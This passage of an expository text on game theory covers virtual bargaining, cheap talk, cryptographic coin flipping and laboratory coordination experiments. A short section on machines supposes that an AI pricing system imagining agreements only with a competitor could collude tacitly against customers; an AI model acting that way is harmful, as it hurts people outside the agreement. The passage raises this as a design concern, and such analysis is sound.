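where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the agreed strategies, *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and *r*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ) is the other player's best response to *s*ᵢ. If the other player has several equally good responses, *i* assumes they will choose the one that is best for *i*. An agreement is feasible under this definition if neither player can raise their own worst payoff by changing their own strategy.

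In the Boobytrap game, if the players agree to set traps, each player's worst payoff is 29, because the other player's best response to a trap is to cooperate. A player who doesn't set a trap might get 30, but the other player's best response is then to defect, which lowers the first player's worst payoff to 10. A cautious player will therefore give up 1 point to set the trap.

The same reasoning applies to the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and then whoever named the higher amount pays the other $2. It always pays to name $1 less than the other player, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $1. If they instead agree on $100 and one cheats by naming $99, the other still gets $97. Every other agreement has a lower worst payoff, so virtual bargainers name $100.

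The theory thus favours agreements that remain worthwhile even if the other person cheats. This is why it recommends trust in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cheating costs the other player $3, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where the victim gets the worst payoff in the game. This pessimism is a strong assumption, because someone who thinks cheating is unlikely might accept a riskier agreement with a higher payoff. In their later work, Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater leave a version with probabilities for future research.

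### Bargainers and team members

Like team reasoning, virtual bargaining starts from what the players could do together, but virtual bargainers keep their separate aims and look for a plan both would accept. In the Boobytrap game, team reasoners who wanted the highest total would cooperate without traps and get 30 each. Virtual bargainers would each pay for some traps in case the other player cheats.

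The theories can also lead to different outcomes when neither player can cheat. Given a choice between (10, 1) and (5, 5), a team that maximises the total would choose (10, 1), while virtual bargainers would choose (5, 5). A team that maximised the product of gains would also choose (5, 5). A more basic difference is that virtual bargaining doesn't require the players to see themselves as on the same side. Melkonyan and colleagues apply it to a standoff between police and a hostage-taker, who may both understand before they speak that the police will stay back as long as the hostages are safe.

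In his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), Radzvilas concludes that team reasoning and virtual bargaining each plausibly describe one type of decision-maker, but neither fully explains how people coordinate. One difficulty arises when the two types play each other. If a team reasoner aims for (10, 1) and a virtual bargainer aims for (5, 5), both get nothing.

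### Ties and the disagreement point

The imagined negotiation may not have a clear result. In the (4, 1)/(2, 2) concert game, the two pure equilibria tie when the disagreement point is (0, 0), because the product of the players' gains is 4 at both. They still tie if the disagreement point is the mixed equilibrium, which pays (4/3, 2/3). The gains are then 8/3 and 1/3 at Bach and 2/3 and 4/3 at Stravinsky, so the product is 8/9 at both.

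Players without a shared coin could use a focal point to break the tie. Misyak and Chater give the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same make of car. If both think of Ford first, it is a natural proposal in their imagined negotiation. Virtual bargaining therefore depends on salience when the payoffs don't determine the choice.

In *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), Radzvilas raises a deeper problem. He argues that a game with several equilibria has no unique disagreement point, because any of them could result if talks fail. To choose one, the players would first have to solve the equilibrium selection problem that virtual bargaining was meant to solve. He illustrates this with the following game.

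| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 6, 11 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: bottom | 4, 4 | 8, 7 |

The pure equilibria are (6, 11) and (8, 7). Suppose each player treats their own favourite as the disagreement point. Player 1 starts from (8, 7) and finds no agreement that would benefit both, since moving to (6, 11) would lower player 1's payoff by 2. Player 2 starts from (6, 11) and rejects moving to (8, 7) for the same reason. Player 1 therefore plays bottom, player 2 plays left, and each gets 4, which is less than either would get at the other's favourite.

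Melkonyan and colleagues use a definition that avoids this. They take a player's worst payoff in each feasible agreement and set the player's disagreement payoff at the lowest of these. In Radzvilas's game, the disagreement payoffs are (4.8, 5.5), the same as in the mixed equilibrium. The product of the players' gains over these payoffs is 1.2 × 5.5 = 6.6 at (6, 11) and 3.2 × 1.5 = 4.8 at (8, 7), so both players would choose (6, 11). Agents that share this rule can use it, but the definition doesn't show that strangers would independently settle on the same disagreement payoffs.

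Even with an agreed starting point, the product rule can rank very different outcomes equally. In *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), Radzvilas considers a game with equilibria at (10, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 10), and a disagreement point of (1, 1). The products of the gains are 9 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 9, so all three equilibria tie. He argues that the players would settle on (4, 4), because a player offered only 2 could threaten to walk away. That player would lose 1 by doing so, and the other would lose 9.

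His alternative, the benefit-equilibrating solution, selects the agreement at which the players' sacrifices are most equal. Each sacrifice is measured as a share of the player's maximum possible gain. At (4, 4), both players give up two thirds of their maximum gain. At (10, 2), player 1 gives up nothing and player 2 gives up eight ninths. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the rule compares shares, so it doesn't depend on the units of either player's payoffs.

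Radzvilas also offers a simpler version for players who know only each other's rankings of the outcomes. It counts how many better agreements each player gives up. Suppose the options are (100, 98), (2, 99) and (1, 100). The simple version chooses (2, 99), because it is both players' second choice. The version with shares chooses (100, 98), where player 1 gives up nothing and player 2 gives up only 2%. Counting therefore gives a poor answer when the choice affects a much larger share of one player's possible gain than of the other's.

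The benefit-equilibrating solution still leaves a tie in the asymmetric concert game, because Bach gives player 1 their maximum payoff and player 2 half of theirs, while Stravinsky does the reverse. The rule can also be wasteful. If the options were (10, 8), (8, 10) and (8, 8), and a mismatch gave both players zero, it would choose (8, 8) because both players sacrifice equally there, although (10, 8) would make player 1 better off without making player 2 worse off.

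### Unequal power and people outside the agreement

An imagined agreement reflects any advantages the players would have in real bargaining. Suppose two people can split $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The rule of maximising the product of their gains gives them $5 each. If the first person would instead get $4 without a deal, the rule maximises (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), where *x* is that person's share, and the split becomes $7 and $3.

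Whether this is unfair depends partly on where the advantage came from. People might accept the unequal split if the $4 is what the first person could earn elsewhere, but object if it is what that person could take by force. The product rule gives the same split in both cases. Radzvilas notes that bargaining solutions describe what to expect from self-interested people of roughly equal bargaining power, and many real negotiations don't meet this condition.

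Some players have no bargaining power. In one of Radzvilas's examples, player 1 gets 7 whatever happens, while player 2 gets 6 at one pure equilibrium and 3 at the other. Player 2 has a lot at stake but can't threaten player 1 with any loss. Radzvilas's own solution favours the equilibrium where player 2 gets 6, but he finds even this solution unconvincing here because player 1 has no reason to help bring that equilibrium about.

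Misyak and Chater discuss a similar problem in a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, a second can reject the proposal and leave everyone with nothing, and a third receives a share but has no say. If people cared only about fairness, they would presumably split the money evenly among the three. Virtual bargaining might predict a larger share for the player who can reject the offer than for the bystander, whose consent isn't needed.

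Agreements can also harm people who have no part in them. Melkonyan and colleagues use virtual bargaining to explain how firms might keep prices high without communicating. They consider two firms that sell similar goods and set prices at the same time. Each firm has a reason to undercut the other, but if one raises its price, the other's most profitable response is to raise its own by less. The first firm therefore still makes a good profit if the other cheats. The model predicts prices above the Nash equilibrium but below those that would maximise the firms' joint profit.

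The prediction changes if the firms choose how much to produce. If one firm cuts production to push up the market price, the other's most profitable response is to produce more. The firm that cut back is then worse off, so virtual bargainers don't collude. This contrast fits experiments in which people collude more when competing on price than on quantity.

The firms in this model can collude just by recognising what they would have agreed to in private, without meeting again or punishing each other. Such collusion is difficult to prosecute because competition authorities typically need evidence of an explicit discussion. The outcome may be fair between the two firms, but it harms their customers, who would never have agreed to it. Melkonyan and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning can sustain corruption and codes of behaviour in organised crime.

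### Commitments over time

Many agreements involve a series of actions, and each person may be tempted to stop once they have what they want. Suppose two farmers take turns helping each other with the harvest. On the last day, the farmer whose turn it is has nothing more to gain by helping. If the other farmer foresees this, they have no reason to help the day before, and so on back to the first day. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it implies that perfectly selfish farmers would never start helping.

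Melkonyan and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that people imagine a single agreement covering the whole interaction and keep to it. In their Gas Station game, a motorist stops at an isolated station with no police nearby. Filling the tank costs the attendant 4 and is worth 8 to the motorist. The motorist then decides whether to pay 6, after which the attendant decides whether to start a fight in which each loses 10. If the motorist pays and nobody fights, each gains 2.

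By backward induction, the attendant wouldn't fight over an unpaid bill, because fighting would turn a loss of 4 into a loss of 14. The motorist therefore wouldn't pay, so the attendant would refuse to provide gas. If they reason as virtual bargainers, their agreement includes a threat by the attendant to fight with probability *π* if the motorist doesn't pay. A motorist who refuses to pay expects 8 − 10*π*, which is no better than the 2 from paying if *π* is at least 0.6. The motorist pays, and there is no fight.

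Threats aren't always necessary. In a version of the Centipede game, two players take turns with two piles of money that start at $1 and $4. On each turn, a player can end the game by taking the larger pile, which leaves the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both piles. Backward induction implies that the first player will take $4 immediately and leave $1. An agreement to pass on all six turns would give the first player $256 and the second $64. If the second player broke it on the last turn by taking $128, the first would still get $32. The worst payoffs under the agreement are $32 for the first player and $64 for the second, far above $4 and $1, so virtual bargaining theory predicts that both will keep passing.

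Repetition also makes cooperation feasible in the prisoner's dilemma. In Melkonyan and colleagues' version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −7 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets −10. Suppose the players agree to cooperate for ten rounds, and agree that if one defects, the other will defect for the rest of the game. The most profitable way to cheat is to defect only in the last round. This leaves the other player with 9 × (−1) − 10 = −19, compared with −70 if both defect throughout.

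The theory also supports turn-taking. In another version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −6, while a lone cooperator gets −10 and a lone defector gets 0. Taking turns to cooperate gives each player an average of −5. Virtual bargainers will prefer to switch every round rather than every two, because this limits how much one player can lose if the other stops reciprocating. They still need some way to decide who goes first.

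These results depend on the players keeping to the original agreement. Melkonyan and colleagues also analyse players who imagine a new negotiation at every step. An attendant who renegotiates in this way over an unpaid bill has no reason to fight, so the threat fails and the trade never happens. The cooperative agreements in the Centipede game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma fail too. In these games, the freedom to renegotiate makes both players worse off.

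The theory assumes that people can commit themselves in this way, but it doesn't fully explain how. For example, a player on the last turn of the Centipede game can take an extra $64 without consequences. Melkonyan and colleagues suggest that emotions such as anger help people carry out costly threats, and they stress that others must know the threats will be carried out. Commitment is also risky. If a motorist honestly believes the gas was free, the motorist and the attendant have imagined different agreements, and an attendant who carries out the threat will start a fight that harms both.

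### Proposals for machines

In *How could we make a social robot?* (2023), Chater argues that a machine would need something like virtual bargaining to work with people as an equal. Even a short interaction involves too many small agreements to discuss, including agreements about what words and gestures mean. He illustrates this with a game in which one player knows what is under three boxes and can mark one of them, and the other decides which to open. Both players gain points for bananas and lose points for scorpions.

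If there is one banana, the obvious agreement is to mark it. If there are two bananas and one scorpion, marking the scorpion is better, because the other player can then open both remaining boxes. People typically make this switch without discussing it, although it reverses the meaning of the mark. They do it less often if the person opening the boxes doesn't know how many bananas there are. A machine would therefore have to reason about what its partner knows as well as which code would work best.

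Chater sees several obstacles to building such a machine. It would need a much better theory of bargaining than game theory currently provides, because real negotiations depend on things like status, reputation and precedent. Even the sale of a single item is difficult to model if neither side knows what it is worth to the other. The machine would also have to imagine the same agreement as its partner. To do so, it would have to use only knowledge and reasoning that they share, because an argument that only one of them notices could lead them to different agreements. A machine can't assume, as people can with each other, that its partner thinks much as it does.

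He concluded that social robots were still very far off, partly because large language models learn patterns in text without trying to communicate. His examples are poor evidence about current systems because they came from GPT-3, a 2020 model that gave absurd answers to absurd questions. But agents without GPT-3's limits would still need to reach the same agreement as their partners. This may be easiest for two copies of one system and harder for systems from different developers, even if all of them reason well.

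*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes a broader approach based on contractualism, the view that what we should do depends on what the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Since reaching real agreements takes a lot of time and resources, the paper proposes that AI systems approximate them with shortcuts that trade off accuracy against effort. For example, a system might follow an established rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation only when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

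This would make imagined agreements more practical, but the difficulties with virtual bargaining would remain. The designers would have to decide what happens if the parties disagree, and an unfair fallback could lead to an unfair agreement. They would also have to decide who counts as a party. A pricing system that imagined negotiating only with its competitor could collude with it, whereas one that included customers would have to give weight to their objections. Shortcuts can also cause mismatches, because two systems that would reach the same agreement after careful thought may reach different ones if one follows a rule and the other simulates the negotiation.

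## Theory of cheap talk, messages that cost and bind nothing

Two agents that would imagine different agreements could avoid a mismatch by exchanging messages before they act. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly change any payoff, bind nobody and that the listener can't check. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that these messages still affect what the players get if the listener acts on them. Even a selfish speaker can therefore have a reason to tell the truth, because a misinformed listener will make mistakes, and if the two players want similar things, those mistakes hurt the speaker too.

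### Why a costless message can matter

Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a company that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability and the other suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability, and the company considers both levels equally likely. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she will tell the truth and the company can rely on it. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she will always claim high ability, so her claim conveys no information.

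In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cases where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only to a degree. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The further the two players' interests diverge, the less the speaker can convey, and if they diverge enough, the speaker can convey nothing.

For example, suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The company sets her workload to match its estimate of her ability, and she wants that estimate to be 10 points too high. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because she would always add something to it, but she can credibly say whether she is above or below 30. The company then estimates 65 if she says above and 15 if she says below. If her ability is 25, she would like an estimate of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she says she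 is below 30. If her ability is 35, she would like 45, which is closer to 65, so she says she is above. If she wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, she could credibly distinguish three ranges. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, no message would be informative. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that in games where one player knows more than the other, a conversation can sometimes do better than a single message.

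Even when Sally and the company want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the company ignores what she says. Since her message has no effect, she may as well choose it at random, and the company is then right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the company would always offer the undemanding job, and a high-ability Sally would get 0 instead of 2.

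Payoffs alone can't rule out babbling or determine what words mean, because the choice of message doesn't directly affect them. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the company understood the code. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, concludes that it matters a great deal in practice whether the players already share a language. Farrell and Rabin assume they do. They think people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The usual meaning works much like a focal point, because each player expects the other to use it even though the payoffs don't favour it.

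### When a stated plan is credible

Players can also use messages to announce what they will do. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with four eateries. Meeting at any of the three good ones is worth 3 to each. The fourth, by the railway station, is the obvious place to meet, but it is worth only 1. If they can't talk, they may both go there. If Susan can say she is going to Eatery 2, they can get 3 each.

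Farrell and Rabin propose two tests of whether Roberto should believe Susan. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to do what she said when she thinks the listener believes her. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's message passes both tests because she wants to go to Eatery 2 if she thinks Roberto will go there, and she wouldn't want to send him there if she were going somewhere else.

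A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once fails both tests. A speaker who persuades the other player to cooperate does better by defecting, and she wants the other player to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself.

In 1990, Robert Aumann pointed out that a message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin present his example as a stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope.

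| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to play safe and hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of the 7 she gets if they compete for rabbits. Aumann argued that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the message, since Artemis would say "stag" whatever she planned. Calliope also has a lot to lose, so hunting stag is worthwhile for her only if she thinks Artemis will do the same with probability at least 7/8.

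The economist Joseph Farrell thought it was enough for a message to be self-committing. If Artemis is confident that Calliope believes her, she has no reason to lie, since 9 is more than 8. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) explains that the danger comes from a speaker who expects the listener to play safe anyway but sees some chance of persuading her. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but they still expect talk to help the hunters a good deal, and experiments with people mostly support them.

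In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling explain how talk could help. They combine level-*k* reasoning with a slight preference for honesty, which makes people tell the truth if they have nothing to gain by lying. A level-0 speaker chooses an action at random and truthfully announces it, so a level-1 listener believes what she hears. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to act at random, so she announces rabbits and hunts them. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe her, so she announces stag and hunts it. The hunters therefore catch the stag if the speaker reasons at level 2 or above and the listener at level 1 or above.

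This result depends on the preference for honesty. Ellingsen and Östling cite a proof by Pei-yu Lo that assumes only rationality and common knowledge of the language. Under those assumptions, Artemis always announces stag, but she may then hunt either animal.

Another reply, from Crawford (2017) in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, is that Aumann's argument limits the hunters to a fixed list of announcements. In a real conversation, Artemis could acknowledge that hunting stag is risky for both of them and explain why she thinks it is still the better choice. Crawford expects this to work better than a bare announcement, but he knows of no model that fully captures the difference.

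Aumann's objection is harder to answer when the speaker has private information. In Baliga and Morris's example, two firms decide whether to invest, and each earns 100 if both do. The cost of investing is 90 for firm 2. For firm 1, it is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. If its cost is 110, firm 1 never invests. Firm 2 therefore expects at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing, so without talk neither firm invests.

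Now suppose firm 1 can announce its cost. If each firm also loses 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm 1 doesn't want firm 2 to invest, so it tells the truth. Both firms then invest whenever firm 1's cost is low. If each firm instead gains 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm 1 would claim to have a low cost. Firm 2 can't trust the announcement, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium, even though joint investment is slightly more valuable than in the first case.

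### When both players announce a plan

In Bach or Stravinsky, an announcement of either concert is both self-committing and self-signalling, but the players may announce different concerts. Farrell (1987) studied this problem in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, using firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one.

In the simplest version of Farrell's model, both players announce an action at the same moment. If the announcements match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, the players ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium. Farrell assumes that both players follow the same strategy because they have no way to decide who should yield.

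In the (3, 2)/(2, 3) game, each player in the mixed equilibrium chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. They match 2 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 48% of the time, and each expects 1.2. Now let *p* be the probability that a player announces their favourite. A player who does so gets 3 if the other gives way and expects 1.2 from the fallback if the other insists too. A player who gives way gets 2 if the other insists and expects 1.2 if both give way. In equilibrium, the two announcements must be equally good:

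3(1 − *p*) + 1.2*p* = 2*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 9/13, or about 69%. The announcements match 2 × 9/13 × 4/13 of the time, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases, the players have a 48% chance of choosing matching actions by luck. Overall, they choose matching actions about 70% of the time, and each expects a payoff of about 1.75. That is much better than the 1.2 they would expect without announcements, but well short of the 2.5 they would expect with a shared fair coin.

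Further rounds of announcements help only to a limited extent. With two rounds, each player's expected payoff is about 1.96. However many rounds there are, this payoff never exceeds 2, and the players still fail to match at least one time in five. A player who expects another chance has less reason to give way now, so in the first of two rounds each player insists about 84% of the time.

The limit of 2 is what each player would get at the other's favourite concert. Farrell and Rabin cite a more general result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, no player should expect less than this in any plausible equilibrium, because a player can always give up and let the other choose.

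Talk helps less when the conflict is greater. If the payoffs are (*a*, *b*)/(*b*, *a*), with *a* larger than *b*, the chance of matching approaches 2*b*/(*a* + *b*) as the number of rounds of talk grows. For (2.1, 2)/(2, 2.1), it approaches about 98%. For (9, 1)/(1, 9), it approaches only 20%, compared with 18% without talk.

These figures depend on Farrell's assumptions that players believe certain announcements and reach an equilibrium. In *Let's talk it over*, Crawford (2017) replaced the equilibrium assumption with level-*k* reasoning and found partial support for Farrell's account of how players use language.

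### Making a fair coin from messages

The players can do better with messages that don't announce a plan. Suppose they agree that each will send 0 or 1 simultaneously, and that equal numbers mean Bach and unequal numbers mean Stravinsky. If player 2 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the numbers will match half the time whichever one player 1 sends. Player 1 therefore can't bias the result, and neither can player 2 if player 1 randomises in the same way. They can then follow the result like a coin toss they both saw, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, calls this a jointly controlled lottery.

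The same method can produce other odds. If each player sends 0, 1 or 2, and they choose Stravinsky only when the sum is divisible by 3, they choose Bach with probability 2/3. Again, the odds are guaranteed if at least one player randomises evenly.

Farrell and Rabin mention a similar scheme but doubt that people would arrive at it in ordinary conversation. They expect each person to argue for their own favourite outcome instead. The players also need to know in advance what the numbers mean. Developers could build a shared code into their agents, but strangers would first have to agree on one.

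The messages must be simultaneous. If player 2 sees player 1's number first, player 2 can send the other number and always get Stravinsky. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Alice first commits to a secret choice, in a form that Bob can't read and she can't change. Bob then guesses, and Alice reveals her choice.

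Blum's method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two large primes and tells Alice the product, *n*, but not the primes. Alice picks a number at random, squares it, divides by *n* and sends Bob the remainder. With *n* = 21, for example, a remainder of 4 could have come from 2, 5, 16 or 19. A simple calculation separates 2 and 19 from 5 and 16, so Bob guesses which pair contains Alice's number. She then reveals the number, and he checks that it gives the remainder she sent.

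Bob can't do better than chance, because both pairs give the same remainder. To cheat, Alice would need to know a number from each pair. But anyone who knew both 2 and 5 could work out the factors of 21, since 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. Alice therefore can't cheat unless she can factor *n*. Blum used primes of 80 digits, which were large enough in 1981 but would be too small today.

Alice still learns the result before Bob does, so she could hang up if she lost. Blum had the parties sign their messages so that a judge could force them to finish. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that messages alone can't fully solve this problem if the other party must still produce a result after someone quits. At least one party can always bias that result, though the bias it can be sure of achieving shrinks with more rounds. With ten rounds, that party can raise the probability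 of one side of the coin from 50% to at least 51.2%.

In the concert game, each player knows which concert the other prefers, so they can remove the incentive to quit by agreeing that anyone who quits loses the toss. If Alice hangs up, Bob goes to his favourite concert, and her best response is to join him. This works better than tossing again, which would let a loser keep quitting until she won. However, the rule also penalises a player whose connection fails.

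### When only one player speaks

Letting only one player speak is a simpler way to avoid conflicting announcements. If player 1 announces Bach, player 2 has good reason to believe it and choose Bach too. The players always match, but the speaker gets the better outcome. The table compares this with the other arrangements in the (3, 2)/(2, 3) game.

| Arrangement | Chance of matching | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
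|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both announce, one round | 70% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Both announce, many rounds | Approaches 80% | Approaches 2 | Approaches 2 |
| Only player 1 speaks | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| Fair coin made from messages | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The listener gets 2, as much as either player could expect from an unlimited exchange of announcements. One-way talk is therefore less equal than two-way talk in Farrell's model, but leaves the listener no worse off. One-way talk was also the most effective arrangement when Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested people in a game of this kind.

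The players still have to decide who speaks. If they decide by a fair toss, each again has an expected payoff of 2.5. If custom always lets the senior person speak first, the arrangement is just as efficient but always favours the same people.

### What talk cannot do

Talk can help players choose between equilibria, but it can't enforce an agreement that isn't an equilibrium. This is why promises don't help selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Repeated play can change this by making cooperation an equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut production and return to normal if either cheats. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. But it may not be self-signalling, because each firm would like its rival to cut production even if it doesn't plan to cut its own.

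Vida and Forges (2011) note in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* that when two players have no private information, ordinary conversation can produce only the game's Nash equilibria and random mixtures of them. The players cannot reach other arrangements because both hear everything. Blume illustrates this limit with the game of Chicken.

| | Player 2: yield | Player 2: insist |
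|---|---|---|
| Player 1: yield | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Player 1: insist | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the players toss a coin to choose between (5, 2) and (2, 5), each can expect 3.5. A mediator could do better by choosing at random among the three outcomes other than (0, 0) and privately telling each player only their own action. A player told to insist knows the other will yield, so insisting gives 5 instead of 4. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding gives 3 on average and insisting gives 2.5. Both follow the advice, and each expects about 3.67. The plan would fail if the mediator announced both actions publicly, because a player who knew the other was going to yield would insist.

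Blume shows that imperfect understanding can replace the mediator. He imagines a physician and a lawyer who simulate a coin toss by exchanging random messages, each in their own jargon. Each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other, and neither knows whether the other has understood. A player who understands the other follows the toss, and one who doesn't yields. This produces the same three outcomes as the mediator, with the same odds. Vida and Forges report that cryptographic methods can also replace the mediator if the players have limited computing power.

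Cheap talk also can't settle which idea of fairness applies. In the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game, a player who wants the largest total can credibly announce Bach, and a player who wants the largest minimum can credibly announce Stravinsky. Their announcements do reveal the disagreement before they choose a concert.

They could then agree to toss a coin, but they would have to choose the odds. They can use messages to simulate either a fair coin, as Nash's solution requires, or one that lands on Bach with probability 2/3, as equal sacrifice requires. Player 1 would prefer the 2/3 coin and player 2 the fair one, so they would have to bargain again over which to use.

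## Laboratory experiments with people

The players in the concert game might have to bargain over which coin to use, and we can't determine from theory alone what they would do. Researchers have had people play games of this kind, usually for real money, and changed one feature at a time, such as an option's name or who can send a message. Most of these experiments pair people anonymously and don't let them talk, so the players must coordinate within the game itself.

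### Matching when interests coincide

A simple count of successful pairs depends partly on who happened to meet whom. Researchers therefore often use a coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *N* people play and *n*ᵢ of them choose option *i*, the index is

Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, 36 of 42 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. The index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer, is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 75%, compared with about 50% if everyone chose at random. When the two players have different roles, researchers can pair everyone in one role with everyone in the other and calculate how often the pairs would succeed.

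Schelling's puzzles were informal, but later experiments paid people to match each other's choices and confirmed that they are good at it. *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, 1994) reports games whose equilibria differ only in their labels. Mehta and colleagues also showed two players circles and squares on a grid and had them try to assign the circles to the squares in the same way. Rules that can help include closeness, which assigns each circle to the nearest square, and accession, which keeps grouped circles together.

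Success at matching doesn't show how people do it. Bardsley and colleagues compared three instructions in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham: pick an option, guess what someone else picked, or coordinate with someone else. Suppose the options are Rome, Paris, Venice and Hull. Most pickers would probably choose a city they would like to visit. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, people trying to coordinate start from what they think others would pick, so few should choose Hull. Team reasoners might all choose Hull because it is the odd one out, even if nobody would choose it when simply asked to pick.

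The two experiments favoured different theories, but the results in *Focal Points Revisited* at least count against the simpler idea that people respond to a partner who chooses at random.

### When one player gets more

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether labels still help players coordinate when their interests conflict. In one set of games, two players each chose between two divisions of money, labelled X and Y, and were paid only if they chose the same one. In the control game, both options paid each player $5. In the other games, one option paid player 1 more and the other paid player 2 more. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the results.

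| Payoffs if the players match | Chose X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

X was an effective focal point when the payoffs were equal, but an extra 10 cents for one player removed its effect. The players then matched only 38% of the time, less often than if each had tossed a coin. Their average expected payoff was about $1.90, compared with $3.20 in the control game.

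Self-interest explains only part of the pattern. When the larger payoff was $5.10, players who stood to earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. In both cases, partners tended to choose different options.

Crawford and colleagues explained these failures with level-*k* reasoning, which could produce both patterns. Suppose level-0 players choose the option that pays them more 53% of the time. A level-1 player, who assumes their partner is level-0, then expects to match 47% of the time by insisting on their own favourite and 53% of the time by giving way. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, insisting is worth 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40 and giving way is worth 0.53 × $5 = $2.65, so two level-1 players both give way. With payoffs of $6 and $5, insisting is worth $2.82, so both insist.

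Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the games with all payoffs divided by ten or tripled. As the stakes rose, more people chose the salient label in games with equal payoffs, but coordination didn't improve in games with unequal payoffs.

Equal payoffs can attract people even when an unequal outcome would leave nobody worse off. In an experiment by Zoe Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen, two players could coordinate on payoffs of (7, 6) or (6, 6). Player 2 gets 6 either way, so (7, 6) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Only 60% of players in each role chose it. At that rate, two players would match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they chose at random.

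The strength of a cue can also depend on the players' backgrounds. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave participants in the United States and India three coloured options. One favoured the first player, another favoured the second, and the third paid both the same middling amount. Without a salient label, people most often chose the equal option. When the experimenters made an unequal option salient, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more strongly when the cue highlighted the equal option.

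### Claims on a bargaining table

Labels such as X and Y have no natural connection with either player. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) tested cues that do have one, using a "bargaining table" on a computer screen. The table is a grid with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs worth money lie on the grid, and each player separately claims one or more of them. Each player gets the value of the discs they claimed, unless both claimed any of the same discs, in which case both get nothing.

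With two discs, the players in effect have to decide who takes which. In some games, each player's base is closer to a different disc, which suggests that each player should take the closer one. In the control games, both discs are in the middle column, equally far from both bases. The table shows efficiency, the share of the available money that players would get on average.

| Values of the discs | Discs in the middle | One disc near each player |
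|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% |
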